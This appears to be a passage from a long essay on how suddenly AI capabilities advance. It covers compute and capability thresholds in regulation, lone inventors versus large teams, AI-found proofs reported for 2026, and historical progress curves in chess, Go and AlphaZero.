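Law often needs a sharp line where the underlying change is gradual. People don't suddenly mature on their eighteenth birthday, but a date of birth is easy to check. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers can count operations more easily than they can agree on whether a model is AGI.

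A line drawn at a set amount of computation is weak because people care about capability, and computation is only a stand-in for it. Genewein and colleagues report that efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a developer five years from now could match today's performance with about 1/243 of the computation. Unless officials lower the line, increasingly capable models will fall below it.

Thresholds for particular abilities track danger more closely. OpenAI's safety rules include a "critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Fried reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release for more safety testing because the model might reach that level. OpenAI then decided that Astra had reached it, and let only a small group of trusted testers use the model's strongest hacking abilities.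 Unlike Brockman's remarks about AGI, the cybersecurity threshold changed who could use the model and when.

But OpenAI itself wrote this threshold and judged whether Astra had crossed it, much as it once had sole authority to declare AGI. The Next Web points out that the American government's review of the model was voluntary, and that the European Commission's powers to evaluate a model begin only once it is on the market. The threshold's wording is also vague, since people can disagree about what counts as a well-protected system.

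Another limit of narrow thresholds is that they cover only the dangers somebody thought to list, and a general system is worrying partly because it may do things nobody listed. The most useful addition would probably be a threshold for AI that can carry on AI research without people, since a feedback loop would start there if it starts at all. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no definition of AGI captures this ability, so a system might meet the definition and be far from improving itself, or the reverse. Researchers can already measure parts of this ability without first agreeing on what AGI means, as TasteVal did with the choice of experiments.

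## Who makes advances in AI, lone inventors or large groups

If one person could build AGI at home, it might arrive without warning. A project that needs thousands of employees and a data centre is much harder to hide, and other groups will probably be working on the same thing. So who makes advances in AI affects how surprised the public would be and how far ahead the first builder would get.

### Carmack's short program

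John Carmack, the lead programmer of the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, has made a modern case for the lone inventor. When he turned to AGI in 2019, he announced that he would work from home in "Victorian Gentleman Scientist" style, with his son's help. He explained why in 2022 on episode 309 of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. According to transcript.lol, he said the code for AGI would probably be tens of thousands of lines long, not millions, so one person could conceivably write it. He also guessed that researchers were missing fewer than six key insights, each of which would fit on the back of an envelope. This is close to Yudkowsky's view that AI may lack only a few insights, though Carmack adds that one person might supply them all.

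He is probably right about the length of the code. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has published nanoGPT, a program that reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. About 300 lines define the network and another 300 train it. But the program is short because other people have already done most of the work. It relies on PyTorch, a software library with thousands of contributors, and on a huge collection of text. Training takes about four days on eight expensive processors.

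Carmack expected the insights to work together with large numbers of graphics processors and publicly available data. He claimed that one person could have the ideas and write them down, which is much more plausible than one person making everything the program needs.

John Carmack is not working on AGI alone. Thurrott's *John Carmack interview about AGI* quotes a report that his company, Keen Technologies, raised $20 million in August 2022. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, joined him in 2023. In a talk in May 2025, Carmack described a team of about six researchers and showed a robot that learns to play old Atari games with a camera and a real joystick. The team is small for the field, but nothing he showed was close to a general system.

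### Discoveries made more than once

Even when one person makes a discovery alone, someone else is often making it too. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace each arrived at natural selection.

Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention combines things that already exist. Once people have boats and steam engines, somebody will put an engine in a boat. Every generation has talented people, so the timing of an invention depends mostly on when its parts become available. If only one person alive could have made an advance, a second person would be very unlikely to make it within a year or two. When two people do make the same advance at about the same time, it is probably because both could draw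 on something new, such as a recent result or instrument.

In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist of science Robert Merton reported that he and Elinor Barber had examined 264 discoveries that more than one person had made independently. He found at least 32 discoveries in the physicist Lord Kelvin's papers that Kelvin later learned others had also made. Merton concluded that a genius does the work of many lesser scientists, who together would eventually have made the same discoveries.

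Mark Lemley, a law professor, applied the argument to patents in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012). Patent law gives an inventor exclusive rights partly on the theory that nobody else would have solved the problem soon. Lemley argued from surveys of hundreds of important technologies that almost every one was invented by independent teams at nearly the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed papers for the telephone at the patent office on the same day in 1876.

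These lists leave out discoveries made only once, so 264 examples of multiple discovery can't show that most discoveries are multiples. Merton replied to this objection that many discoveries that seem to have been made once are hidden multiples, because scientists often abandon a project when they see that someone else has published the result. This surely happens, but his conclusion that *all* discoveries are in principle multiples is almost impossible to test.

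In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price offered a way to estimate the missing cases. He pictured 1,000 blindfolded people, each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples. On average each apple gets one hand, but some get several and others get none. The table compares the expected numbers with Merton's list.

| People who reach the same apple | Expected number of apples | Discoveries on Merton's list |
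|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | not counted |
| 1 | 368 | not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

In this model, discoveries made once outnumber the multiples by 368 to 264, even though every apple was equally easy to reach. A discovery made once is therefore weak evidence that only one person could have made it. But nobody picks another 368 of the apples, so an advance can be within reach and still not be made, which counts against calling it inevitable. The close fit is less impressive than it looks, since anyone can choose the number of apples and people to match the list. The last row also suggests that some discoveries are much easier to reach than others.

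Critics also dispute what counts as the same discovery. In a reply to Lemley, John Howells and Ron Katznelson argued that such histories can blur what each inventor added. For example, Joseph Swan and Thomas Edison both made electric lamps with carbon, but Edison's thin, high-resistance filament was much better suited to lighting a district from one power station.

### From two graphics processors to a data centre

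AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won a major contest by a wide margin in 2012, is about as close as modern AI comes to the work of a lone inventor. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained it in five or six days on two video-game graphics processors, which cost about $500 each when they came out.

Yet the three researchers relied on the work of many other people. They trained AlexNet on ImageNet, a collection of pictures that about 49,000 online workers had helped to label. AlexNet's basic design dated from the 1980s. In 2011 Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland had already won a traffic-sign recognition contest with similar networks trained on graphics processors. If Krizhevsky had chosen another subject, someone else would probably have got a comparable result on ImageNet within a few years.

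Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer design in 2017. They trained their largest version on eight processors in three and a half days. According to a note in their paper, Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing the older kind of network with self-attention, which lets the model relate every word in a passage to the others. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first models, and Noam Shazeer proposed several of the central components. Attention came from earlier work on translation by Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio.

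According to Franzen, the OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark described GPT-6 Astra's training run as the company's largest and the first to use more than 100,000 "DBUs" at Stargate, its data centre project. A DBU is not a standard unit, so the figure is not necessarily a count of processors.

| System | People | Machines used for training |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 3 authors | 2 graphics processors |
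| Transformer (2017) | 8 authors | 8 graphics processors |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | a company with thousands of employees | more than 100,000 DBUs |

The rows don't measure quite the same thing. The AlexNet and transformer papers each demonstrated an idea, while OpenAI built a product for a very large number of customers. A few people can still have an idea that changes the field, but turning it into a leading system takes data, chips, money and a large staff. Different organisations may do the two jobs, as when Google's researchers published the transformer and OpenAI used it to build GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Someone who found Carmack's missing insights would still have to build such a system, or persuade a large company to build it, before the ideas leaked or somebody else had them.

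Clark also said that Astra was the first OpenAI model whose predecessors had played a major role in supervising its training. If models take on more of this work, building a leading system could take fewer people even as the number of machines keeps rising.

### A hypothesis refuted twice on one day

In October 2026 AI itself produced a multiple discovery. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. Take *n* switches and a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them, such as "A is on, or B is off, or C is on". The task is to decide whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes 2^n steps. Researchers had found quicker methods, but in the worst case each extra switch still multiplied the work by a fixed factor. The hypothesis was that this is unavoidable:

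> For some constant c > 0, every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

The exponential time hypothesis is false. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), a Turkish news report, an internal OpenAI model refuted it on 16 October, and OpenAI finished checking the proof the next day with Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. Also on 16 October, an internal Claude model at Anthropic found the core of another algorithm that refutes the hypothesis, with no human input. OpenAI announced its result on 26 October, and Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* a few hours later. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* describes the proofs as almost identical and quotes Impagliazzo as completely shocked that everything happened on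 the same day.

Hundreds of papers had relied on the hypothesis, and nobody had refuted it in 27 years. The problem did not change in October, so presumably the models had become more capable. Both companies train on much of the same published research with similar methods, so their discoveries are less independent than Newton's and Leibniz's. The shared date is also less surprising than it looks, because laboratories are attacking so many problems at once that some of their solutions are likely to coincide. OpenAI had released manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems a few weeks earlier, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

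This case is strong evidence against the lone inventor view, since the hypothesis would have been disproved that day even if one of the two companies had not been involved. It isn't evidence against sudden change, because several groups can be close to the same discovery and it can still surprise nearly everyone, including the people who proposed the hypothesis.

The practical gain is tiny. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) puts the exponent in the algorithm's running time at roughly *n* × log log *n* ÷ √log *n*, times a constant. The factor multiplying *n* shrinks towards zero, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but very slowly. Leaving out the constant, it is 0.66 for 2^100 switches and 0.16 for 2^6000. By the paper's estimate, algorithms of this family become faster than the best earlier method on general 3-SAT only when the puzzle has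 about 2^6000 switches, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

Researchers quickly took up the results. In *The Exponential Time Refutation*, a post of 28 October on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog *Computational Complexity* (2026), Lance Fortnow called OpenAI's proof the week's big news. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes a candidate to replace the hypothesis. The candidate rules out any method that takes about 2^(n^c) steps, for any fixed c below 1. The new algorithms are too slow to disprove it, and Brunner and colleagues show that it can be used in the usual way to argue that other problems are hard.

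Naming an inventor is harder when an AI model makes the discovery. Anthropic's paper lists "Claude (Anthropic)" as its author, and OpenAI's lists only "OpenAI". According to Engadget, OpenAI will not seek academic credit for its models' discoveries and has asked groups of outside experts to credit the researchers whose ideas the models used. Impagliazzo told The Standard (*Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026) that he would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof and whose hand he could shake.

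### Ten thousand agents and two mathematicians

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million Millennium Prize Problems is whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two. Staff gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the simpler Euler equations, which leave out friction, and found a blowup with no outside force. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them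 the Euler solution. Staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished roughly 88 hours after the first agents started.

If all 10,000 agents had run the whole time, they would have worked 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. The comparison is rough, since the agents are copies of one model and probably duplicate much of each other's effort. But it shows that a project can take an enormous amount of labour and still finish in less than four days.

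Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the same family of problems. By mid-August, with help from several companies' models, they had proved that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* describes the dispute that followed. Buckmaster had put drafts into Codex. When he learned that OpenAI's proof also used a smooth outside force, he called this "a bright red flag", because he knew of almost nobody else taking that route.

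OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the pair's work before its release, and says nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It wrote that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. There is an innocent explanation for the shared route, since the official problem includes versions with an outside force and OpenAI tried every version. Buckmaster says he is accusing nobody and doesn't know whether OpenAI used his data.

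Even by OpenAI's account, the discovery was not fully independent, because the company had heard a rumour that a famous problem might be within reach. That is valuable information for anyone deciding where to spend millions of dollars. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Live Science, warned that a rumour alone can now set off a huge AI effort that overtakes the original project. He fears that researchers will stop sharing promising ideas.

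Both groups also depended on two people who had not used AI. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had found a way to build a blowup from an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved flow. By 2023 they had made it work for a version of the Euler equations, but the outside force was rough when they combined the layers. The remaining step was to make that force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls the two men the heroes of the story. The unusual idea came from a pair of researchers outside the mainstream, which is closer to the traditional picture of invention than anything in the ETH case, and the large group completed the work.

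### One person directing many agents

Small teams still make advances in mathematics. Buckmaster and Alpöge got their Euler result as a pair, though they relied heavily on AI. On 20 November Alpöge also announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he found it with help from Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean code. The organisation that develops Lean checked the code and said it was fully confident in the proof.

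This looks like the lone inventor again, with AI agents instead of human assistants. Someone still has to choose the problem and decide which approach deserves more effort, and one person can now do that for a project that would once have needed a large team. But thezvi, in *AI #196*, credits the proof to "Claude and Levent Alpoge", and adds that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. Another proof has no obvious human inventor. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes a proof of Valiant's conjecture, about the limits of efficient calculation, that lists an internal Claude model as its author. Anthropic states in its notes that no human mathematician has checked it.

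Whoever directs the agents also depends on the people who built them and the company that owns them. According to Live Science, OpenAI estimates that a customer would have paid $15 million for an effort like its Navier–Stokes run, about 15,000 times the price of AlexNet's two graphics processors. Paturi, in the same interview as Impagliazzo, worries that concentrated access to such tools will decide who can take part in research and who sets its agenda.

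A person directing AI agents alone would need even more to build AGI than to produce a proof. Agents might soon write all the code that Carmack had in mind, and even suggest the missing insights, but somebody would still have to train the system. The nearest thing to a lone inventor would be a person who controls a data centre, like Nathan Bateman, the head of a search company in *Ex Machina*. Rivals with similar models might succeed at almost the same time, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with the hypothesis in October. Such a project could still surprise the public more than a conventional laboratory's work would, because it would have fewer human employees who could reveal it.

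## What chess, Go and other games show

Progress is easier to trace in games than in mathematics. A mathematical problem is either open or solved, so its solution always looks sudden. Chess programs have been rated for decades, and the ratings show how fast they were improving before and after one beat the world champion.

### How a steady climb produces an upset

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A beginner has a rating of about 800, and the highest that any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The difference between two ratings predicts how well one player will score against the other:

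> expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A win scores 1 and a draw scores 0.5, so equal players should average 0.5 per game.

Suppose a program starts 200 points behind the champion and gains 50 points a year.

| Year | Rating lead | Expected score per game | Chance of winning a six-game match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −200 | 0.24 | 3% |
| 2 | −100 | 0.36 | 13% |
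| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 34% |
| 6 | +100 | 0.64 | 63% |
| 8 | +200 | 0.76 | 85% |

The last column ignores draws, so the program needs four wins. Its rating rises at a steady pace, but in eight years it goes from having almost no chance in a match to being the strong favourite. Someone who doesn't follow the ratings will probably hear of it only when it wins, and will think the change was sudden.

### Chess

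Alan Turing published the first program for a full game of chess in 1951 and worked through its moves on paper. A program that Alex Bernstein and colleagues wrote at IBM in 1957 played at about the level of a human beginner. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell then predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. It took 40 years, with many intermediate steps. A program called Belle reached master level in 1983, and in 1988 Deep Thought, the forerunner of IBM's Deep Blue, beat a grandmaster in a tournament.

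The ratings rose fairly steadily over this period. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) cites an estimate of about 40 points a year from 1960, and finds a fairly smooth gain of 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007.

Deep Blue first played Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in February 1996. It won the opening game, which shocked people around the world, according to the Internet Chess Club (2025), but Kasparov won three of the other five, drew two and took the match 4–2. IBM upgraded the machine, and in May 1997 it won the rematch 3½–2½.

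Deep Blue's two matches against Kasparov show that it was close to his level, but six games per match are far too few to measure how much it improved between them. By the Elo formula, its score in the first match fits a machine 120 points weaker than Kasparov, and its score in the second fits one about 60 points stronger. A gain of 180 points in fifteen months would be more than three years of ordinary progress, but the result of such a short match can easily be 100 points out in either direction.

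AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the year machines overtook people at 2006 rather than 1997. In 2006, 49 years after Bernstein's program, Rybka 1.2 reached a rating of 2902, above Kasparov's human record of 2851. The date is approximate, because the machine ratings come from games between programs, and *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts the crossing a year earlier. Matches between humans and machines also support a date in the mid-2000s, since the best players and programs were fairly evenly matched for most of the decade after the 1997 upset. Vladimir Kramnik, Kasparov's successor, drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew a match with Deep Junior in 2003. Deep Fritz then beat Kramnik 4–2 in 2006.

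### The largest jump on the chess list

The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated programs since 1984. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress in those ratings up to 2018. The largest was a "four year discontinuity in 2008". Elsewhere, AI Impacts dates the jump to 2007 and puts it at a bit over five years.

The two figures refer to the same event. The leading program was rated 1631 at the end of 1984, 2935 at the end of 2007 and 3238 at the end of 2008.

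> progress per year, 1984–2007: (2935 − 1631) ÷ 23 ≈ 57 points
>
> gain in 2008: 3238 − 2935 = 303 points, or 5.3 years of progress
>
> minus the year that passed: 4.3 years

The larger figure measures all the progress made in 2008, while the smaller one, 4.3 years, measures how far that progress was ahead of the trend. The smaller figure is correct by AI Impacts' own method, which subtracts the time elapsed. The correct date is 2008, because ChessBase's *Rybka Fritz lead on the computer rating lists* dates the rating of 3238 to a list released that September. The other date probably came from a chart of year-end ratings, on which the steep line begins at 2007.

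Part of the jump came from faster computers. In 2008 the association moved its leading programs to machines with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, which by Grace's account raised the average rating by 120 points. Without those points, the jump shrinks to about two years of progress. The rest seems real, because a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time and also caused jumps on two lists that had not changed their hardware.

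After the jump, the top rating stayed roughly flat for several years. The old trend would have reached 3238 in early 2013, so comparing only the start and end of that period would have shown nothing unusual. Growth has since been slower. Sandin's *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* puts the leader at 3586 at the end of 2023, an average gain of 23 points a year since 2008. One likely reason for the slowdown is that the strongest programs draw most of their games with each other, which narrows the gaps between their ratings.

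Faster computers and better software both contributed to the long improvement in chess programs. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* tested old and new versions of Stockfish, one of the best chess programs, and attributed 30 to 50% of the recent gain to computing power and the rest to software. Progress is less likely to stop or jump suddenly when it comes from two such sources than when it depends on one.

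### Go before AlphaGo

In Go, two players place stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. A player usually has far more possible moves than in chess, and nobody had found a simple way to tell who was ahead. Beginners start at about 30 kyu and move down to 1 kyu as they improve. The amateur dan grades come next, rising to about 7 dan, and professionals have a separate scale. A weaker player can receive a handicap of extra stones at the start, with one stone worth about one amateur grade.

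Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968. In 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, a program called Handtalk won a prize for beating a child who was training to play professionally, but it needed a head start of 11 stones.

Grace found that Go programs improved by roughly a stone a year, though not evenly. In one series of challenge matches, the handicap they needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but it did not change in three other years. From 2009 to 2013 a leading program, Zen, gained close to one dan a year on an internet server and reached the level of a strong amateur. Individuals, pairs and university groups wrote nearly all of these programs.

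### How AlphaGo worked, and whom it beat

A Go program can't examine every continuation, so it has to choose which moves to examine and estimate how good the resulting positions are. The best programs before AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many imagined games from the current position and explores the moves that have done well further. For AlphaGo, Google's DeepMind laboratory added neural networks to this search. A "policy network" narrowed the search by suggesting promising moves, which it learned to do from human games and then from playing against itself. A "value network" learned to estimate the chance of winning from the positions the search reached.

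In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games, though he won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. It was the first program to beat a professional without a handicap. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, and in March an improved version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, 4–1. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates superhuman play to 2017, more than 30 years after programs had passed human beginners.

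### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Yudkowsky uses AlphaGo as an example of a program that broke the trend with few new ideas. *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016) stresses that the two matches were five months apart and that one company with a big insight had leapt ahead of everyone else. DeepMind had not bought parts from the firms that sold Go programs or needed their accumulated refinements. This contradicted Robin Hanson's view that progress comes from an economy of specialists trading their improvements.

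Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, published a more sceptical analysis, *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, on the eve of the match with Lee. He asks how much of the gain would remain after allowing for three factors.

Progress in computer Go was already speeding up. A program by two Facebook researchers had gained two or three dan in a few months with the help of neural networks, and an experimental version of Zen had briefly reached 7 dan. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated from the progress of Go programs to predict superhuman play in four years, which was about one year too early. Progress slowed after his prediction, so the same extrapolation made in 2015 would have given a later date.

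The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program had used. Changing only the hardware raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2200, an amateur level, to well over 3000, a professional level. With a single graphics processor, it would have been only slightly better than the best older programs.

**Effort.** DeepMind had a team of 15 to 20 people, including experts in computer Go, while many of its rivals had only one or two people.

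Handicap games that DeepMind reported in 2016 give a rough estimate of AlphaGo's jump. A version running on one machine gave the leading commercial programs four free stones and still won most of the games, so it was four or five stones stronger. That is four or five years of progress at a stone a year, or eight to ten if the trend had slowed to half a stone a year. On raw playing strength, Yudkowsky was right that AlphaGo broke the recent trend, but the jump was probably below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The jump would be smaller still against the newest versions of the rival programs, which the test did not use.

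Brundage's case is better when playing strength is compared for a given amount of hardware, although nobody has measured this properly. AI Impacts thought the question important enough to include in a list of projects for other researchers, quoted in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*.

The strongest evidence against an explanation based on hardware came after Brundage wrote. In October 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. After three days of training it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. It ran on four of Google's specialised chips (TPUs), while the older version had used 48, so better ideas had evidently mattered a great deal. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, points out that the program discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and became stronger. This is evidence, at least in Go,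 against the view that accumulated human knowledge prevents rapid gains.

The effort Brundage describes explains the jump in Go, but it was still a jump. Like aviation in 1903, Go in 2015 had few people working on it, so a well-funded team could make several years of progress at once. A similar jump is less likely with AGI because many people are racing to build it.

DeepMind's lead didn't last long either. The Chinese company Tencent had a Go program of professional strength by early 2017, and in 2018 Facebook released one that won all its games against four top professionals. DeepMind had helped its rivals by publishing its methods, which a company that thought it was close to AGI might not do.

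We know less about how smoothly AlphaGo improved inside DeepMind. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* raises the questions of how many designs the team discarded and how good the second-best one was. If each attempt had been slightly better than the one before, the jump would have come partly from the team revealing only the finished program.

### AlphaZero: nine hours and sixty years

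In December 2017 DeepMind extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the new program, AlphaZero. DeepMind gave AlphaZero only the rules of each game, and it started with random moves.

AlphaZero has one network, which takes a position and produces two things: a probability for each possible move (*p*) and a prediction of the final result (*v*), from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A tree search uses these to look ahead and returns better probabilities (π). When the game ends with the result *z*, training adjusts the network to reduce this error:

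> (z − v)² − π · log p

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong result, and the second when it gave a low probability to moves the search preferred. The full formula also has a small penalty for extreme settings of the network. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better moves to imitate.

DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to play the practice games and 64 newer ones to train the network.

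| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Practice games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Time to pass an earlier leading program | 4 hours (Stockfish) | under 2 hours (Elmo) | 8 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee) |
| Result of a 100-game match | 28 wins, 72 draws | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 60 wins, 40 losses |
| Rating lead implied by the match | 100 points | 400 points | 70 points |

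The opponents in the matches were Stockfish, Elmo and AlphaGo Zero after three days of training.

AlphaZero went from random chess moves to the level of the best existing program in four hours, passing through every level of human play on the way. A person who played ten games a day for sixty years would need about 200 lifetimes to play the 44 million games it played in training.

But this was hardly a jump for computer chess. A lead of 100 points is less than two years of progress at the old rate, and the version of Stockfish that AlphaZero beat was already about a year old. In a longer match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, for a lead of about 50 points. Sixty years of gradual improvement in chess programs had made Stockfish so strong that even a program that learned chess in a day was only slightly better.

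In its nine hours of training, AlphaZero played practice games that would have taken a single TPU about five years. It also had powerful hardware during the match. gjm, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, guessed that Stockfish might have gained 240 points from equivalent computing power, more than AlphaZero's whole margin. This is only a guess, because the two kinds of chip do such different work, but since hardware may explain the margin, the result can't show which method was better.

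The jump in shogi is harder to judge. A 400-point lead would be seven or eight years of progress at the rate of computer chess. But shogi programs had only recently begun to beat human champions and may have been improving faster, in which case the lead would represent fewer years of progress.

AlphaZero also made a much larger jump on a metric that few people were following, the strength of chess programs that learn how to judge a position. Silver and colleagues list several earlier programs of this kind, including NeuroChess, which won 13% of its games against an ordinary program in the 1990s. Giraffe, which Matthew Lai wrote for a master's thesis in 2015, played at the level of an international master, which suggests a rating of roughly 2400. Two years later, DeepMind's figures put AlphaZero a little below 3500. Lai was by then one of AlphaZero's 13 authors, and the work had grown from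 one student's project to that of a large team with thousands of chips. Most people who wanted a strong chess program didn't care whether it had taught itself, so this was a jump in a single feature, the kind that AI Impacts found more common.

AlphaZero's training is also a small, real example of a system using its own improvement to improve further. Its progress accelerated past human level and then slowed down. AlphaZero went from random play to Stockfish's level in four hours, then gained something like 100 Elo points in the next five. Draws hide part of the later gain in chess, and AlphaGo Zero kept improving during a 40-day run. Still, progress didn't keep accelerating, because further gains became harder to find. A similar loop in AI research could behave differently, because an AI system might redesign its own network or training method, which AlphaZero never did.

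### How long programs stay near human level

Yudkowsky also concluded from AlphaGo that human ability covers only a narrow band of possible ability. In his view, a program is either far worse than people or far better, and the time in between shrinks as computing power grows. He joked that programs had been about as good as the best human Go players for "a week in late January".

Chess programs took about 49 years to cross the human range, measured from beginner to champion, and Go programs took more than 30. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) gives about 21 years from beginner to high professional level in StarCraft, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. These figures don't fit the idea that human ability spans a narrow band. But people who fear a sudden takeoff care more about the top of the range, which takes less time to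 cross. In Go, two or three handicap stones separate an ordinary professional from a champion, so a program gaining a stone a year would pass all the professionals in about three years, and one that improved by four stones at once could skip most of the professional range. The top of the range is wider in chess, where a program gaining 50 rating points a year would take almost 14 years to go from 2200, roughly a professional's rating, to Magnus Carlsen's record.

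Lee Sedol's win in the fourth game had already made Yudkowsky less confident. In a note added to his essay, he accepted that a machine might be partly superhuman and still have flaws that people could exploit, and that machines might stay in that state longer than he had thought. Go provided an example in 2023, when Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program much stronger than any human. He slowly encircled its stones in a pattern that another AI had found by searching for weaknesses. A program's rating averages its results against ordinary opponents, so it can hide such a weakness.

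StarCraft II shows that progress can also stop within the human range. DeepMind announced in January 2019 that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, and by that October the program ranked above 99.8% of active players. DeepMind never staged a formal match between AlphaStar and the world's best player. Progress in a game may stop just below the best human level because a company loses interest, rather than because further improvement is difficult.

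Old Atari video games give the best support for a narrow band of human ability. Brundage found that AI was roughly comparable to people at them only in 2014 and 2015. By early 2016 the median score across the games was well above that of a human tester, and the average was about six times the tester's. AI was still poor at a few games, however, and DeepMind didn't have a program that beat the human score on all 57 games in the standard set until 2020. The set as a whole therefore has no obvious date on which AI reached human level, because the median score passed that level several years before the score on the last game did.

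### Strong at one game

Hanson responded to AlphaGo by arguing that a Go program, like most software, has a narrow range of abilities, and that small teams often make large gains in narrow products. In *How Different AGI Software*, he concludes that AlphaGo is not obviously an outlier. He expects a city or an economy to improve more smoothly because it has to do many different things. AGI is more like an economy than a Go program because it also has to do many different things.

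Yudkowsky agrees that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI", but he emphasises that the same simple method worked on one problem after another, without needing experts in each one. AlphaZero is good evidence for this. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes it as the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong.

Silver and colleagues used one general method for all the games, but they trained a separate copy of the program for each, and the copy that had learned chess couldn't play shogi. In Brundage's terms, researchers had found general approaches for building narrow systems, and progress on such approaches need not bring much progress towards general systems.

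Even AlphaGo's method had limits. In Go and chess, both players can see the whole board, while in poker each player has to reason about cards that only the opponent can see. Carnegie Mellon University's Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player poker in January 2017, after its predecessor had lost a similar contest in 2015. Libratus used a different method from AlphaGo's and no neural networks. In 2023 researchers published a single algorithm, Student of Games, that could learn chess, Go and poker, but it was weaker than AlphaZero at chess and Go.

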